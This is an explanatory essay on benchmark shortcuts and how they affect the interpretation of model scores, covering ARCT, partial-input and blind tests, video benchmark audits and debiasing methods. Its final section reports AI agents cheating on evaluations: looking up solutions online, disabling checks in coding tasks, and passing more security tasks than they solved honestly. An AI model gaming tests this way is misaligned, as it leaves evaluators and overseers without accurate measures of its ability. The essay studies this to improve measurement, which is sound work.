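# Human baselines and score interpretation after removing shortcuts from benchmarks

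## Why a benchmark score needs a human score and a guessing score beside it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. The model's score is usually the share of questions it gets right. A score of 77% could be excellent on one benchmark and poor on another, so researchers compare it with the score that guessing would produce and the score that people reach. In both comparisons, researchers assume that right answers come from doing the task. But many benchmarks contain cues, in the wording or the answer options, that help a model or a person pick the right answer without doing the task. Removing those cues may lower the model's score a lot, and may also change the human score.

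Most of the basic ideas are easiest to explain with the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), a small, well-documented example.

### The task and its reference scores

Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017) built *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (ARCT) from reader comments on a debate section of the New York Times. Each question gives a claim and a reason for it. Arguments like these nearly always leave unstated the assumption connecting the reason to the claim, which argumentation theorists call the warrant. The solver has to pick which of two candidate warrants makes the argument work.

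In one question, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The two candidate warrants are that other search engines don't redirect to Google and that all of them do. The first supports the claim. If the second were true, people would have no real choice, and the same reason would point towards the opposite claim.

Crowd workers first wrote the wrong warrant, which explained how the reason could support the opposite of the claim. Workers then changed that sentence as little as possible to make it a warrant for the original claim. After several rounds of checking, 1,970 questions remained: 1,210 for training models, 316 for tuning them and 444 for the final test.

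When each question has two options, random guessing gets half of them right on average. This expected score is called the chance level. Any single run of guessing will usually score a little above or below it. On 444 questions the standard deviation is about 2.4 percentage points, and Habernal and colleagues' random baseline scored 49.1%. A score of 52% is therefore almost no evidence that a model does better than guessing.

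A human baseline is a specific group's score on specific questions under specific conditions. For ARCT, the group was 173 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Habernal and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from the test set and had each person answer ten. Participants averaged 79.8%, and those who reported extensive formal training in reasoning, logic or argumentation averaged 90.9%. General education made almost no difference, and the survey detected no effect from familiarity with the topic.

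ARCT has two human baselines, eleven points apart. The lower one is the average of all 173 participants, including the trained ones, but later papers often present it as the score of "untrained" people. The average for untrained participants alone must be somewhat lower.

### BERT's 77%

Early models did badly in a 2018 open competition on ARCT. *SemEval-2018 Task 12* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and Gurevych, 2018) reported that many entries hardly improved on 50% and that the best scored 71.2%. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, then further trained BERT, a language model Google had released in 2018, on the ARCT training questions. BERT's best run scored 77% on the test set, less than three points below the human average.

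Niven and Kao distrusted the result. Answering the Google question properly requires knowing that Google is a search engine and how redirects relate to monopoly, and the training questions provide neither.

BERT's score looked close to the human score partly because the 77% is the best of twenty training runs, while the 79.8% is an average over people. BERT's median run scored 71.2%, nearly nine points below the average participant and about twenty points below participants with training. Five of the twenty runs failed to learn the task at all. But the median was still far above chance, and that needed an explanation.

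### Counting the cues

Niven and Kao looked for words that turn up more often in right warrants than in wrong ones. They defined three quantities for a word *k* in a dataset of *n* questions:

- Applicability: α = the number of questions in which *k* appears in one warrant and not in the other.
- Productivity: π = the share of those α questions in which the warrant containing *k* is the right one.
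- Coverage: ξ = α / *n*.

Productivity measures how reliable the cue is when a solver can use it, and coverage measures how often a solver can use it. With two options, a model can exploit any cue whose productivity is above one half.

The strongest single-word cue was "not". Exactly one warrant contains it in 64% of the dataset's questions (its coverage), or roughly 1,260 of 1,970. The warrant with "not" is the right one in 61% of those (its productivity), or about 770. Workers wrote the right warrant by minimally editing the wrong one, which probably explains the pattern, since the easiest way to reverse a sentence is to negate it.

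How much is the cue worth? Take a solver that picks the warrant with "not" whenever only one has it, and guesses otherwise. Its expected score is

½ + ξ × (π − ½) = 0.50 + 0.64 × 0.11 ≈ 57%.

That is seven points above chance from one word, but "not" helps much less on the test questions alone. Its coverage there is 77% but its productivity is only 52%, which gives an expected score of about 51.5%, so "not" can't explain BERT's test score by itself. Niven and Kao found weaker signals in other common words ("is", "do", "are") and in pairs such as "will not". BERT also relied on "not" less than simpler models did, and had apparently learned when to ignore it and use something else.

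Counting words will miss such combinations. A more direct check is a partial-input test, in which the solver sees only part of each question. Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claims and reasons that make up the rest of each argument. Its best run still scored 71%.

They then tried to account for the remaining six points. Adding the reason to the warrants raised the best score by four points and adding the claim raised it by two, for a total of 77. I would not rely on that total, because it combines the best runs of separate experiments.

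BERT's median was 67.5% with the warrants alone and fell to 57.4% when the reason was added, so the medians do not add up in the same way. The experiment shows that cues in the warrants could account for most of the 77%, but Niven and Kao had to remove the cues to find out whether they did.

A shortcut is a cue or pattern that yields right answers on a benchmark without the ability its makers wanted to test. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) apply the term to the solver's decision rule, which does well on standard benchmarks but fails under changed conditions. In one of their examples, rats seemed to tell the walls of a maze apart by colour but were smelling the paint. They also distinguish shortcuts from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones of the same kind. A shortcut still works on new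 questions of the same kind, so an ordinary test set will not expose it. BERT scored 77% on ARCT even though the test questions came from later debates than the training questions.

### The mirrored questions

ARCT's design gave Niven and Kao an unusually clean way to remove the warrant cues. The wrong warrant in each question supports the opposite claim, so negating the claim makes that warrant the right one. They added to the original dataset a copy of every question with the claim negated and the right answer switched.

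| | Original question | Mirrored question |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | People can choose not to use Google | People can choose not to use Google |
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Right warrant | Other search engines don't redirect to Google | All other search engines redirect to Google |
| Wrong warrant | All other search engines redirect to Google | Other search engines don't redirect to Google |

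The two versions form a pair of nearly identical questions with different right answers, so a cue that appears in both cannot distinguish between those answers. A solver that uses only the warrants gets the same two sentences both times. If it picks the one with "not" each time, it is right once and wrong once. A solver that scores 71% on the originals using a warrant cue therefore scores 29% on the copies, for an average of 50%.

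Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original questions and tested it on the combined set. Its best run scored 53%, and its median run about 50%. They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The evidence is strong for BERT trained this way, because a model that had learned even part of the intended task should still have scored above chance.

Habernal and colleagues had seen an earlier hint of this when they added the reversed arguments to their training data and their models did no better than guessing. They thought this happened because the opposing claims were worded too similarly for the models to tell them apart.

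A debiased set is a version of a benchmark with the known shortcuts removed or reduced. Nobody can prove such a set free of shortcuts, and the mirrored ARCT probably isn't. Niven and Kao themselves noted that a model trained on negated questions scores above chance on the mirrored set, which they attributed to patterns that link claims to warrants. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021) later tested a stronger model, RoBERTa, on the mirrored set. It averaged 81.5% over five runs, with a best run of 83.1%, and still reached 78.5% when they withheld the reason.

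That last figure may come from some leftover quirk of wording that the claim and warrants share. It may also come from sensible guessing, since a reader could guess, without being shown a reason, that "Google is a harmful monopoly" goes with search engines redirecting to Google. Branco and colleagues searched for single-word cues using Niven and Kao's measures and found none strong enough to explain the score.

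### The missing human score

BERT's score fell from 77% on the original set to 53% on the mirrored set, but Niven and Kao reported a human score only for the original set.

Later papers reused a human score from the original questions for the mirrored ones. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) lists 90.9% as the human score on both sets, and Branco and colleagues also use 90.9%. That is the trained participants' score on the original questions. The choice matters because RoBERTa's 81.5% is about nine points below that score but nearly two points above the other group's 79.8%. Neither group answered the mirrored questions, and no later human score on them has been found.

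People may do worse on the mirrored copies, because the original project checked the reversed arguments less strictly. For the original arguments, workers checked that each reason and claim fitted only one of the two warrants. For the reversed ones, workers matched the wrong warrant to its reason and rated how logical the explanation was, and the project discarded roughly the weakest 30%. Some odd questions still got through. One argues that college students' votes matter because college students have the best chance of knowing history. The right warrant is that knowing history means we won't repeat it, and the wrong one is that knowing history doesn't mean we will repeat it. In the mirrored copy, the claim becomes that their votes don't matter, and the second warrant is supposed to be right. A careful person could fairly object that neither fits.

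If people could only guess on the copies, the copies would be bad questions, and a model's failure on them would be weak evidence about the model. People would still outscore BERT, however. Half of the mirrored test set consists of the original questions, on which people average about 80%. If they guessed on the other half, they would score about 65% overall, against 53% for BERT's best run. If they did as well on the copies as on the originals, they would score about 80%. The average participant's lead over BERT's best run is therefore probably between 12 and 27 points. The direction of Niven and Kao's finding holds in either case, but the size of the gap is unknown.

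### Recent models

Newer models do well on the original questions. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested several open-weight models on ARCT with four worked examples in the prompt and no further training. Llama-3.3-70b scored 0.908, Qwen3-32b 0.876 and Mistral-22b 0.779. These scores are macro-F1, an average over the two answer labels that is usually close to accuracy on a two-option task. Llama's 0.908 can therefore be compared only roughly with the trained participants' 90.9%. None of the three was among the strongest models available by 2026, and there is no known score for a recent model on the mirrored set.

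These scores depended heavily on the test conditions. When Ajjour and colleagues asked Llama to reason step by step before answering, its score dropped to 0.549. Scores across their reasoning tasks suffered partly because models ignored the answer format or never finished, and the scoring program replaced missing answers with random ones. A model can therefore score near chance because the program found no answers in its output.

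BERT's particular failure is less likely here. BERT could learn the habits of ARCT's writers from 1,210 training questions, while a prompted model sees four examples or none, and Llama scored 0.865 with none. A more likely problem is that these models saw the questions during training, because the questions have been public for years. Unlike a shortcut, which works on new questions because the same pattern runs through many of them, a memorised answer works only on a question the model saw in training. It can still work after every cue is removed, as long as that question stays the same.

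In 2021, Branco and colleagues checked for memorisation by searching their models' training text for long runs of words from the test questions. They found none from ARCT, so memorisation is unlikely to explain RoBERTa's score. Their search did not cover the much larger collections of text used to train 2026 models.

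## Measuring what a model can score without doing the task

A partial-input test like Niven and Kao's, which gave BERT only the warrants, works on almost any benchmark whose questions have separable parts. It takes little effort, and a benchmark's makers can run it before release.

### Running a partial-input test

The method became standard through natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a solver reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, a large NLI dataset, where always giving the most common answer scores 34.3%. Crowd workers had written the hypotheses, and often made them false by adding a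 word like "nobody" or "never". In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested hypothesis-only classifiers on ten NLI datasets, and on six of them scored higher than always giving the most common answer.

The obvious input to hide from the model is the one a solver is supposed to need. For a visual benchmark, that is the image or video, and a model's score without it is called its blind score. For a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it is usually the question, which leaves only the answer options.

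The choice of replacement for a missing image also matters. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) replaces the X-ray with no image, one fixed picture of random grey noise, or one photograph of a cat. Besides accuracy, it reports how often the model answers "Yes", since a model that always answers yes scores well if most of the correct answers are yes. It also reports what share of the model's originally correct answers stay the same without the X-ray.

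A reduced question, which keeps only part of the original, can be given to either a prompted or a trained solver. A prompted solver is an existing model that answers reduced questions without being trained on them. A trained solver first learns from reduced questions with their answers. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the steps for the trained version: choosing the part to keep, cutting every training and test question down to it, training a new model from scratch on the reduced training questions, and testing it on the reduced test questions.

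The two solvers can give very different results on the same benchmark. A prompted model can use only what it learned in earlier training and what it can infer from the text in the prompt. A trained model can also learn patterns in how people or programs wrote the questions.

A model's score without doing the task needs to be compared with both chance and the score from always giving the most common answer. If questions have different numbers of options, chance is the average of one divided by the number of options for each question. The hypothesis-only model scored 85.3% on ADD-1 and 86.6% on SPR, two of Poliak and colleagues' datasets with two possible answers each. On ADD-1, always giving the most common answer also scores 85.3%, so the uneven split of answers accounts for the model's whole score. On SPR, the most common answer scores only 65.4%, so about 21 points of the model's score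 must come from the wording of the hypotheses.

Models often answer oddly when part of the question is missing, and a strict scoring program can then produce a misleading score. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) tested a model on QBench-Video, a benchmark about video quality, without showing it the videos. The benchmark's own scoring program rejected most of the answers because the model had put the letters in parentheses. The resulting score was 17.3%, far below the chance level of 37.3%. A more permissive program gave the same answers 50.8%. A partial-input score well below chance is a good reason to read the raw answers.

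An average can hide wide variation. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) finds that, across ten domains, the image adds between 1.2 and 77.3 points of accuracy. It also reports that at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of the questions. That second figure is hard to interpret because, on questions with four options, five independent random guessers would reach 76% by the same count.

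### The Test-set Stress-Test

Most visual benchmarks come with test questions only, so there is no separate training set for a trained solver. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, get around this by training on part of the test set and scoring the rest. Their Test-set Stress-Test works as follows:

1. Remove the images or videos and split the questions at random into five groups, called folds.
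2. Train a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and right answers in four of the folds.
3. Score it on the fifth. On a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability the model gives to the right option. On a numerical question, it is partial credit for how close the answer comes.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the fifth one once, and average over all questions.
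5. Subtract the score that the same model gets on the same questions with no training.

No model scores a question it was trained on. On VSI-Bench, which has 5,130 questions, the whole procedure took about 36 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on the other folds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
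| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding, so some differ by 0.1 from the scores shown.)

VSI-Bench tests models on distances, sizes and counts in videos of rooms, and a program generated most of its questions from templates. The answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". CV-Bench, also built from templates, includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 questions that mention one. A model can't learn these patterns from general knowledge, but it can learn them from a few hundred other questions in the same benchmark.

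The untrained score measures what the model can do with what it already knows, plus some lucky guesses. The gain from training measures what it can learn from the rest of the test set. An ordinary blind test gives only the untrained score, so it would have missed the difference between VSI-Bench and MMStar, whose questions were chosen to require the image. Qwen2-7B's untrained scores were 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, both close to chance. Training then added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

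MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images from many subjects, shows the opposite pattern. Training on the other folds did not help, yet GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without seeing an image. (GPT-4o's figure is the share of right answers, while Qwen2-7B's 34.2 is an average probability, so one can't be subtracted from the other.) Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge the model gained in its original training. They also find that blind scores on MMMU rise with the size of the language model, while those on VSI-Bench stay flat. Their conclusion is plausible, but "knowledge" here includes any MMMU answers that GPT-4o memorised, and the subtraction can't separate memorised answers from an understanding of chemistry or art history.

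A benchmark's makers can remove a learnable pattern by varying the answers or rewriting the templates, but these changes don't stop a model from answering from prior knowledge. To deal with that, the makers need to write different questions or accept that the benchmark measures knowledge and vision together.

Learnable patterns can also raise scores in practice, even when developers don't train on test answers. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 new questions about other rooms, made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score with video rose from 36.7 to 57.1, but its blind score, measured without video, rose almost as much, from 25.9 to 44.7. Much of the improvement may therefore not reflect better spatial understanding.

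Gains of about five points should carry little weight. MMMU's gain changes from −0.7 to +5.4 points when the score is the share of right answers rather than an average probability, and CV-Bench's gain varies between about 13 and 18 points across reruns. Random folds could also inflate gains by putting questions about the same room in both the training and test sets, though on VSI-Bench, keeping each room's questions together lowers the gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

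### Blind scores in 2026

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on six image and video benchmarks, three of them medical, giving the models each question with its usual prompt but without the image. The models often described an image anyway, in detail and without sign of doubt, a behavior the paper calls a mirage. On average, they kept 70 to 80% of their normal scores.

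That figure is a plain ratio, the blind score divided by the score with images, and it makes no allowance for guessing. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. If a model scores 70% on such questions with images and flips a coin without them, it "keeps" 71% of its score. A fairer measure subtracts the chance level from both:

share kept above chance = (blind score − chance) / (full score − chance)

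On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, so its score without images was 71% of its score with them. Each question has five options, so random guessing would score 20%. Subtracting that from both scores lowers the share to 57%, which is still a serious problem for a benchmark that is supposed to test whether a model can read microscope images.

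Asadi and colleagues also report that, in every pairing of model and benchmark, the score without images was larger than the number of points the images added. Their counts don't quite support this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 MicroVQA questions (32%) without images and scored 68.8% with them, so the images added about 37 points.

Asadi and colleagues also ran a second condition, in which they told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its scores fell on all three benchmarks tested this way. They suggest that a model answering as if it had the image draws on patterns it doesn't use when told to guess. They did not test that mechanism directly, and the second prompt also asked for reasons, so the two conditions differ in more than one respect. Many benchmark makers look for questions that don't need the image by asking a model to guess. Whatever caused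 the drop, this method will probably miss some of those questions, so it is safer to run both prompts and report the higher score.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with every X-ray removed. On the benchmark's held-out test questions, it outscored all the leading image models they compared it with and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. The radiologists could see the X-rays but had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source, so the comparison doesn't show who is better at reading X-rays. Since a model can outscore radiologists on ReXVQA without seeing any X-rays, such a score is not evidence that it can read them.

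#### How much of a video score is left without the video

Piercy and colleagues measured blind scores on six video benchmarks with Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model from July 2026. The last two columns of this table are calculated from their scores.

| Benchmark | Chance | Blind | With video | Plain share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 47.6 | 80.6 | 59% | 46% |
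| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 49.4 | 74.7 | 66% | 32% |
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 40.3 | 86.7 | 46% | 30% |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 40.4 | 84.1 | 48% | 26% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 26.7 | 68.2 | 39% | 25% |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 37.8 | 82.6 | 46% | 12% |

The average falls from 51% to 29% after the correction. The order of the benchmarks also changes. NExT-QA and Perception Test look equally bad by the plain ratio, but the share kept above chance is more than twice as large on NExT-QA.

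Replacing the video with a black screen gave nearly the same scores as leaving it out. Piercy and colleagues also tried five simple rules that need no model, such as picking the longest option or the one that shares the most words with the question. The best rule for each benchmark scored 3 to 10 points above chance. They chose that rule after seeing the answers, so a rule chosen in advance might score lower, but the result shows how crude some of the cues are.

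Answer options could also help a model that has the video. An agent that searches a long video in steps could use them to decide where to look. Piercy and colleagues hid the options from three agents until it was time to answer. In all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark, the score was within 3.4 points of the normal multiple-choice score. The options therefore seem to help mostly with choosing an answer, and much less with finding the evidence. Hiding them during the search doesn't remove the cues they contain, because the agent still sees them when it answers.

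#### An audit of 115 video benchmarks

Six benchmarks could be an unlucky selection. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, using up to 300 questions from each. They tried five levels of restricted input, each adding something to the one before:

- **Options:** a model sees only the answer options, or a simple rule always picks the commonest answer position.
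- **Text:** a model sees the question and the options.
- **Other questions:** the solver can also learn from the benchmark's other questions and their answers, much as in the Test-set Stress-Test.
- **One frame or captions:** a model sees a single frame, or written descriptions of 32 frames.
- **Disturbed video:** a model sees the frames in shuffled order, or only a tenth of the video.

A benchmark's exploitability at a given level is the score of the best solver so far minus the chance score. The benchmark "breaks" at the first level where that solver scores within five points of a reference model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, that sees 32 frames in the right order.

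| First level at which a benchmark breaks | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Options | 17 |
| Text | 13 |
| Other questions | 5 |
| One frame or captions | 27 |
| Disturbed video | 15 |
| None | 38 |

Solvers can exploit shortcuts in 35 of the 115 benchmarks without seeing any frames. Given only the answer options, Claude Opus 5 scored up to 63 points above chance on one benchmark.

A break does not always mean a large shortcut. Suppose that random guessing scores 25% and the reference model scores 29%. Guessing is within five points of the reference model, so the benchmark breaks at the options level even if its options contain no cues. Song and colleagues note that breaks at this level are especially common where the reference model scores close to chance. The 13 text-level breaks are better evidence of shortcuts, because on most of those benchmarks the reference model scores far above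 chance and a model without the video nearly matches it.

Of the benchmarks released in 2025 and 2026, 34% broke before solvers received any visual input, compared with 19% of those released through 2024. Stronger solvers can't explain the difference, because both groups were tested with the same ones. However, the older group has only 26 benchmarks, so its rate is uncertain. Song and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from using language models to write questions and answers, but they did not test this.

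The results also depended on what a benchmark is meant to measure. Of 18 benchmarks on the order and timing of events, six failed the options-only test and ten passed every level of testing. Shuffling the frames is the natural check for such benchmarks, but it is unnecessary for the six whose options reveal the answers.

### What a low score can miss

A partial-input test can only find cues in the part of the input that the solver sees. Feng and colleagues showed this with an artificial version of SNLI. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, choosing the words so that only the pair revealed the answer. When the premise contained A, for example, B in the hypothesis meant "true", F meant "false" and D meant "open". B could mean "false" or "open" with a different premise word. A model that sees only one sentence therefore gains nothing from the code, while a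 model that sees both can get every question right without understanding either sentence.

They then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. A BERT model trained on hypotheses alone scored 70.1%. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving about 15% of the questions it had previously got wrong. In one case the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis said a boy was crying. SNLI's premises come from photo captions, and children in captions that mention a camera are often smiling at it, so the model correctly answered that the hypothesis was false.

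Feng and colleagues count the whole gain as a shortcut because the extra noun looks useless to a person. That is probably too strict, since the noun can carry some real information about the premise. In another of their examples, the noun is "train", from a caption about a toy train, and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. Still, a test on part of the input can miss patterns that involve the rest. For instance, a test on ARCT's warrants alone could not find the patterns that Niven and Kao suspected between claims and warrants.

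For visual benchmarks, a blind score near chance therefore does not rule out shortcuts that use the image. For instance, a model might recognise an object in a single frame without following the action. Song and colleagues' last two levels test for such shortcuts, and broke 42 benchmarks that had passed every test without visual input.

### Whether a high score is always a flaw

The opposite mistake is to attribute every point above chance to a superficial shortcut. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models the answer options from three text benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer. The highest score was 58.5%, by LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, where the solver picks the most plausible continuation of a text and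 chance is 25%. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may explain part of that score.

They then tested three explanations. To check for memorisation, they showed the models each question with either four identical copies of the right answer or four blank options. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and the models almost never scored higher than they would have by always picking the most common answer. They also had the models judge each option separately as true or false. On ARC (school science questions) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so comparing the options helped them.

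Finally, they asked the models to guess the missing question from the options and then answer the question they had guessed. They examined 43 ARC cases in which LLaMA-2 picked the right answer this way and its guessed question made sense. In 42% of them, the guessed question meant the same as the real one.

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) followed this up with twelve newer models, some of which write out their reasoning before they answer. All twelve scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The written reasoning contained some shallow tricks, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves, or tried to infer the question. When models tried to infer the question on ARC, their guess matched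 the real one in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered wrongly.

The 2025 paper concludes that success on partial input is not always a flaw, since a model that reconstructs a science question from its four answer options is using knowledge of science. However, a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, though these traces passed three standard checks. A model that had partly memorized a public benchmark would also guess the original question unusually often. None of the guesses matched an original word for word, but the paper does not rule out that the benchmark leaked into the training data.

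How much this matters depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. On ARC, inferring the question takes some of the knowledge that ARC is meant to test. On a benchmark of chest X-rays, inferring what the X-ray probably shows takes medical knowledge, but it replaces reading the X-ray, which is the skill the benchmark was built to check. So the argument is a good defence of some text benchmarks but a weak defence of visual ones. Even for ARC the defence is partial, because inferring a question doesn't show quite the same ability as answering it when asked.

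Changing a suspected shortcut in a single question can show whether a model relies on it. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine without seeing the question, because the other three belong in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle.

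*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice questions, shows that the measured effect of shortcuts depends heavily on how they are defined. Models score much higher on questions that they can answer from the options alone. But when the toolkit also checks how the models reached those answers and flags only the questions where they used shortcuts, models score slightly lower on the flagged questions than on the rest. Deleting every question that a model can answer from the options is therefore likely to remove many sound, easy ones.

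### Whether models use the cues they could use

A high partial-input score shows that a model could get many questions right without the missing part, but not that it ignores that part when it is there. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI and a related dataset. They trained a RoBERTa model on complete questions and selected questions that a simpler model could answer from cues. They kept the sentence that seemed to contain the cue and edited the rest to change the right answer. In one example, the hypothesis says that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a green field, which makes the hypothesis false, and the edited premise puts her in the Sahara, which makes it true.

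A model that relied only on the cue would keep giving the old answer and get nearly all of the 600 edited questions wrong. A simple model that uses only words and short phrases got 16% right on the SNLI half and 24% on the other half. RoBERTa got roughly three quarters of all the questions right, so it was using the whole question most of the time.

The title of Srikanth and Rudinger's paper overstates its results. RoBERTa scored 91% on ordinary SNLI questions, about 73% on the edited ones, and only 42% on edits that turned an open hypothesis into a true one. Some of the drop may come from the edited sentences being harder, but Srikanth and Rudinger attribute part of the remaining errors to strong cues. In the text, they conclude more cautiously that a high partial-input score is a warning that a model might be ignoring the rest of the question, and that another test is needed to find out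 whether it is.

A high score on partial input is sometimes a valid warning that a model relies on shortcuts. BERT scored 71% on ARCT from the warrants alone, and it failed on the mirrored questions. But RoBERTa scored almost the same on SNLI from the hypotheses alone, 70%, and it still used the premises when it had them.

Srikanth and Rudinger's edits test whether a model uses the context. Changing the cue and leaving everything that should matter alone tests whether the model also uses the cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this with models that judge where an AI agent's work went wrong. It moves a cue within the record of the agent's work and leaves the error where it was, so any change in the verdict must come from the cue. A model can fail one test and pass the other, and a model that uses both the context and the cue will respond to both kinds of edit.

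## Removing the shortcuts and checking what was removed

Once a partial-input test finds shortcuts, a benchmark's makers can delete the affected questions, rewrite the answer options, pair each question with a near-copy that has a different answer, or move questions between the training and test sets. If an AI agent got some right answers by cheating, the makers can also keep every question and stop counting those answers. These changes usually lower the score, but the new score means something different in each case.

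### What each method does to the score

Deleting questions takes the least work. MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, began this way. According to Brown and colleagues, its makers first removed the questions that text-only models answered correctly. If the model itself stays the same, so do its answers to the surviving questions, and the deletion changes only the average:

fall in score = share of questions deleted × (score on deleted questions − score on surviving questions)

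The score therefore falls whenever the model did better on the deleted questions, whether it used shortcuts on them or just found them easy.

SWAG and HellaSwag, which ask a solver to choose how a text continues, keep the question and replace wrong options. A language model writes the wrong options, a second model tries to spot them, and the makers replace the ones it spots easily. This is a form of adversarial filtering, which removes or replaces the questions or answer options that a chosen model predicts most easily. The new score measures how well a solver can tell right answers from wrong ones selected to fool that model. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, warn that models may learn to recognise machine-written options.

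Paired questions leave the shortcut in place but make it useless. The best-known pairs come from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written questions about what a pronoun refers to. For example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it's too large in one version and too small in the other. Changing that one word changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. As on the mirrored ARCT questions, a solver that relies only on what the two sentences share gets exactly one question in each pair right and scores 50%. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, that solver scores zero, while a random guesser would get a quarter of the pairs. VQA v2 applies the method to photos by asking the same question about two images that have different answers.

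Pairing doesn't remove cues in the words that differ. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a sentence in which lions ate the zebras because "they" are predators, paired with a version in which "they" are meaty. A model can work out who "they" are in both versions by associating "predators" with lions and "meaty" with zebras. The paper cites an earlier count that found such associations in 13.5% of the original Winograd questions, even though experts had written the questions to avoid them.

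Re-splitting keeps the same questions but changes which are used for training and which for testing. VQA-CP does this with an existing set of questions about photos, so that the common answers differ between the two parts. For example, "2" might be the usual answer to "how many" questions in training but a rare one in the test. A model that learned to say "2" will then do badly, and its fall in score shows how much it relied on answer frequencies. This works only for models that learn from the training part. For a model that answers from a prompt, the new test set is just another selection of questions. The method can also give a model too high a score, since one that has learned to avoid the common training answers would gain from the reversal without looking at the photos.

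Agents working on long tasks can cheat in ways that don't depend on cues in the wording. NIST, the US standards agency, found some agents that looked up solutions online and others that disabled the checks in a coding task. Evaluators can read the transcripts and discount such successes. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,518 transcripts from 22 models on a set of computer-security puzzles. When the models were not instructed against cheating, they passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% with no sign of cheating.

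The lower figure probably understates what the models can do, because an agent that looked up an answer might also have been able to work it out. When Kouremetis and colleagues told the models not to cheat, honest solves rose from 27% to 36% among the 21 models with valid runs in both conditions. The discounted score therefore measures what a model achieved honestly in one run, which depends partly on the instructions it was given.

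The way cheating attempts are scored can determine the result. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes in half of its attempts. Counting cheating attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate.

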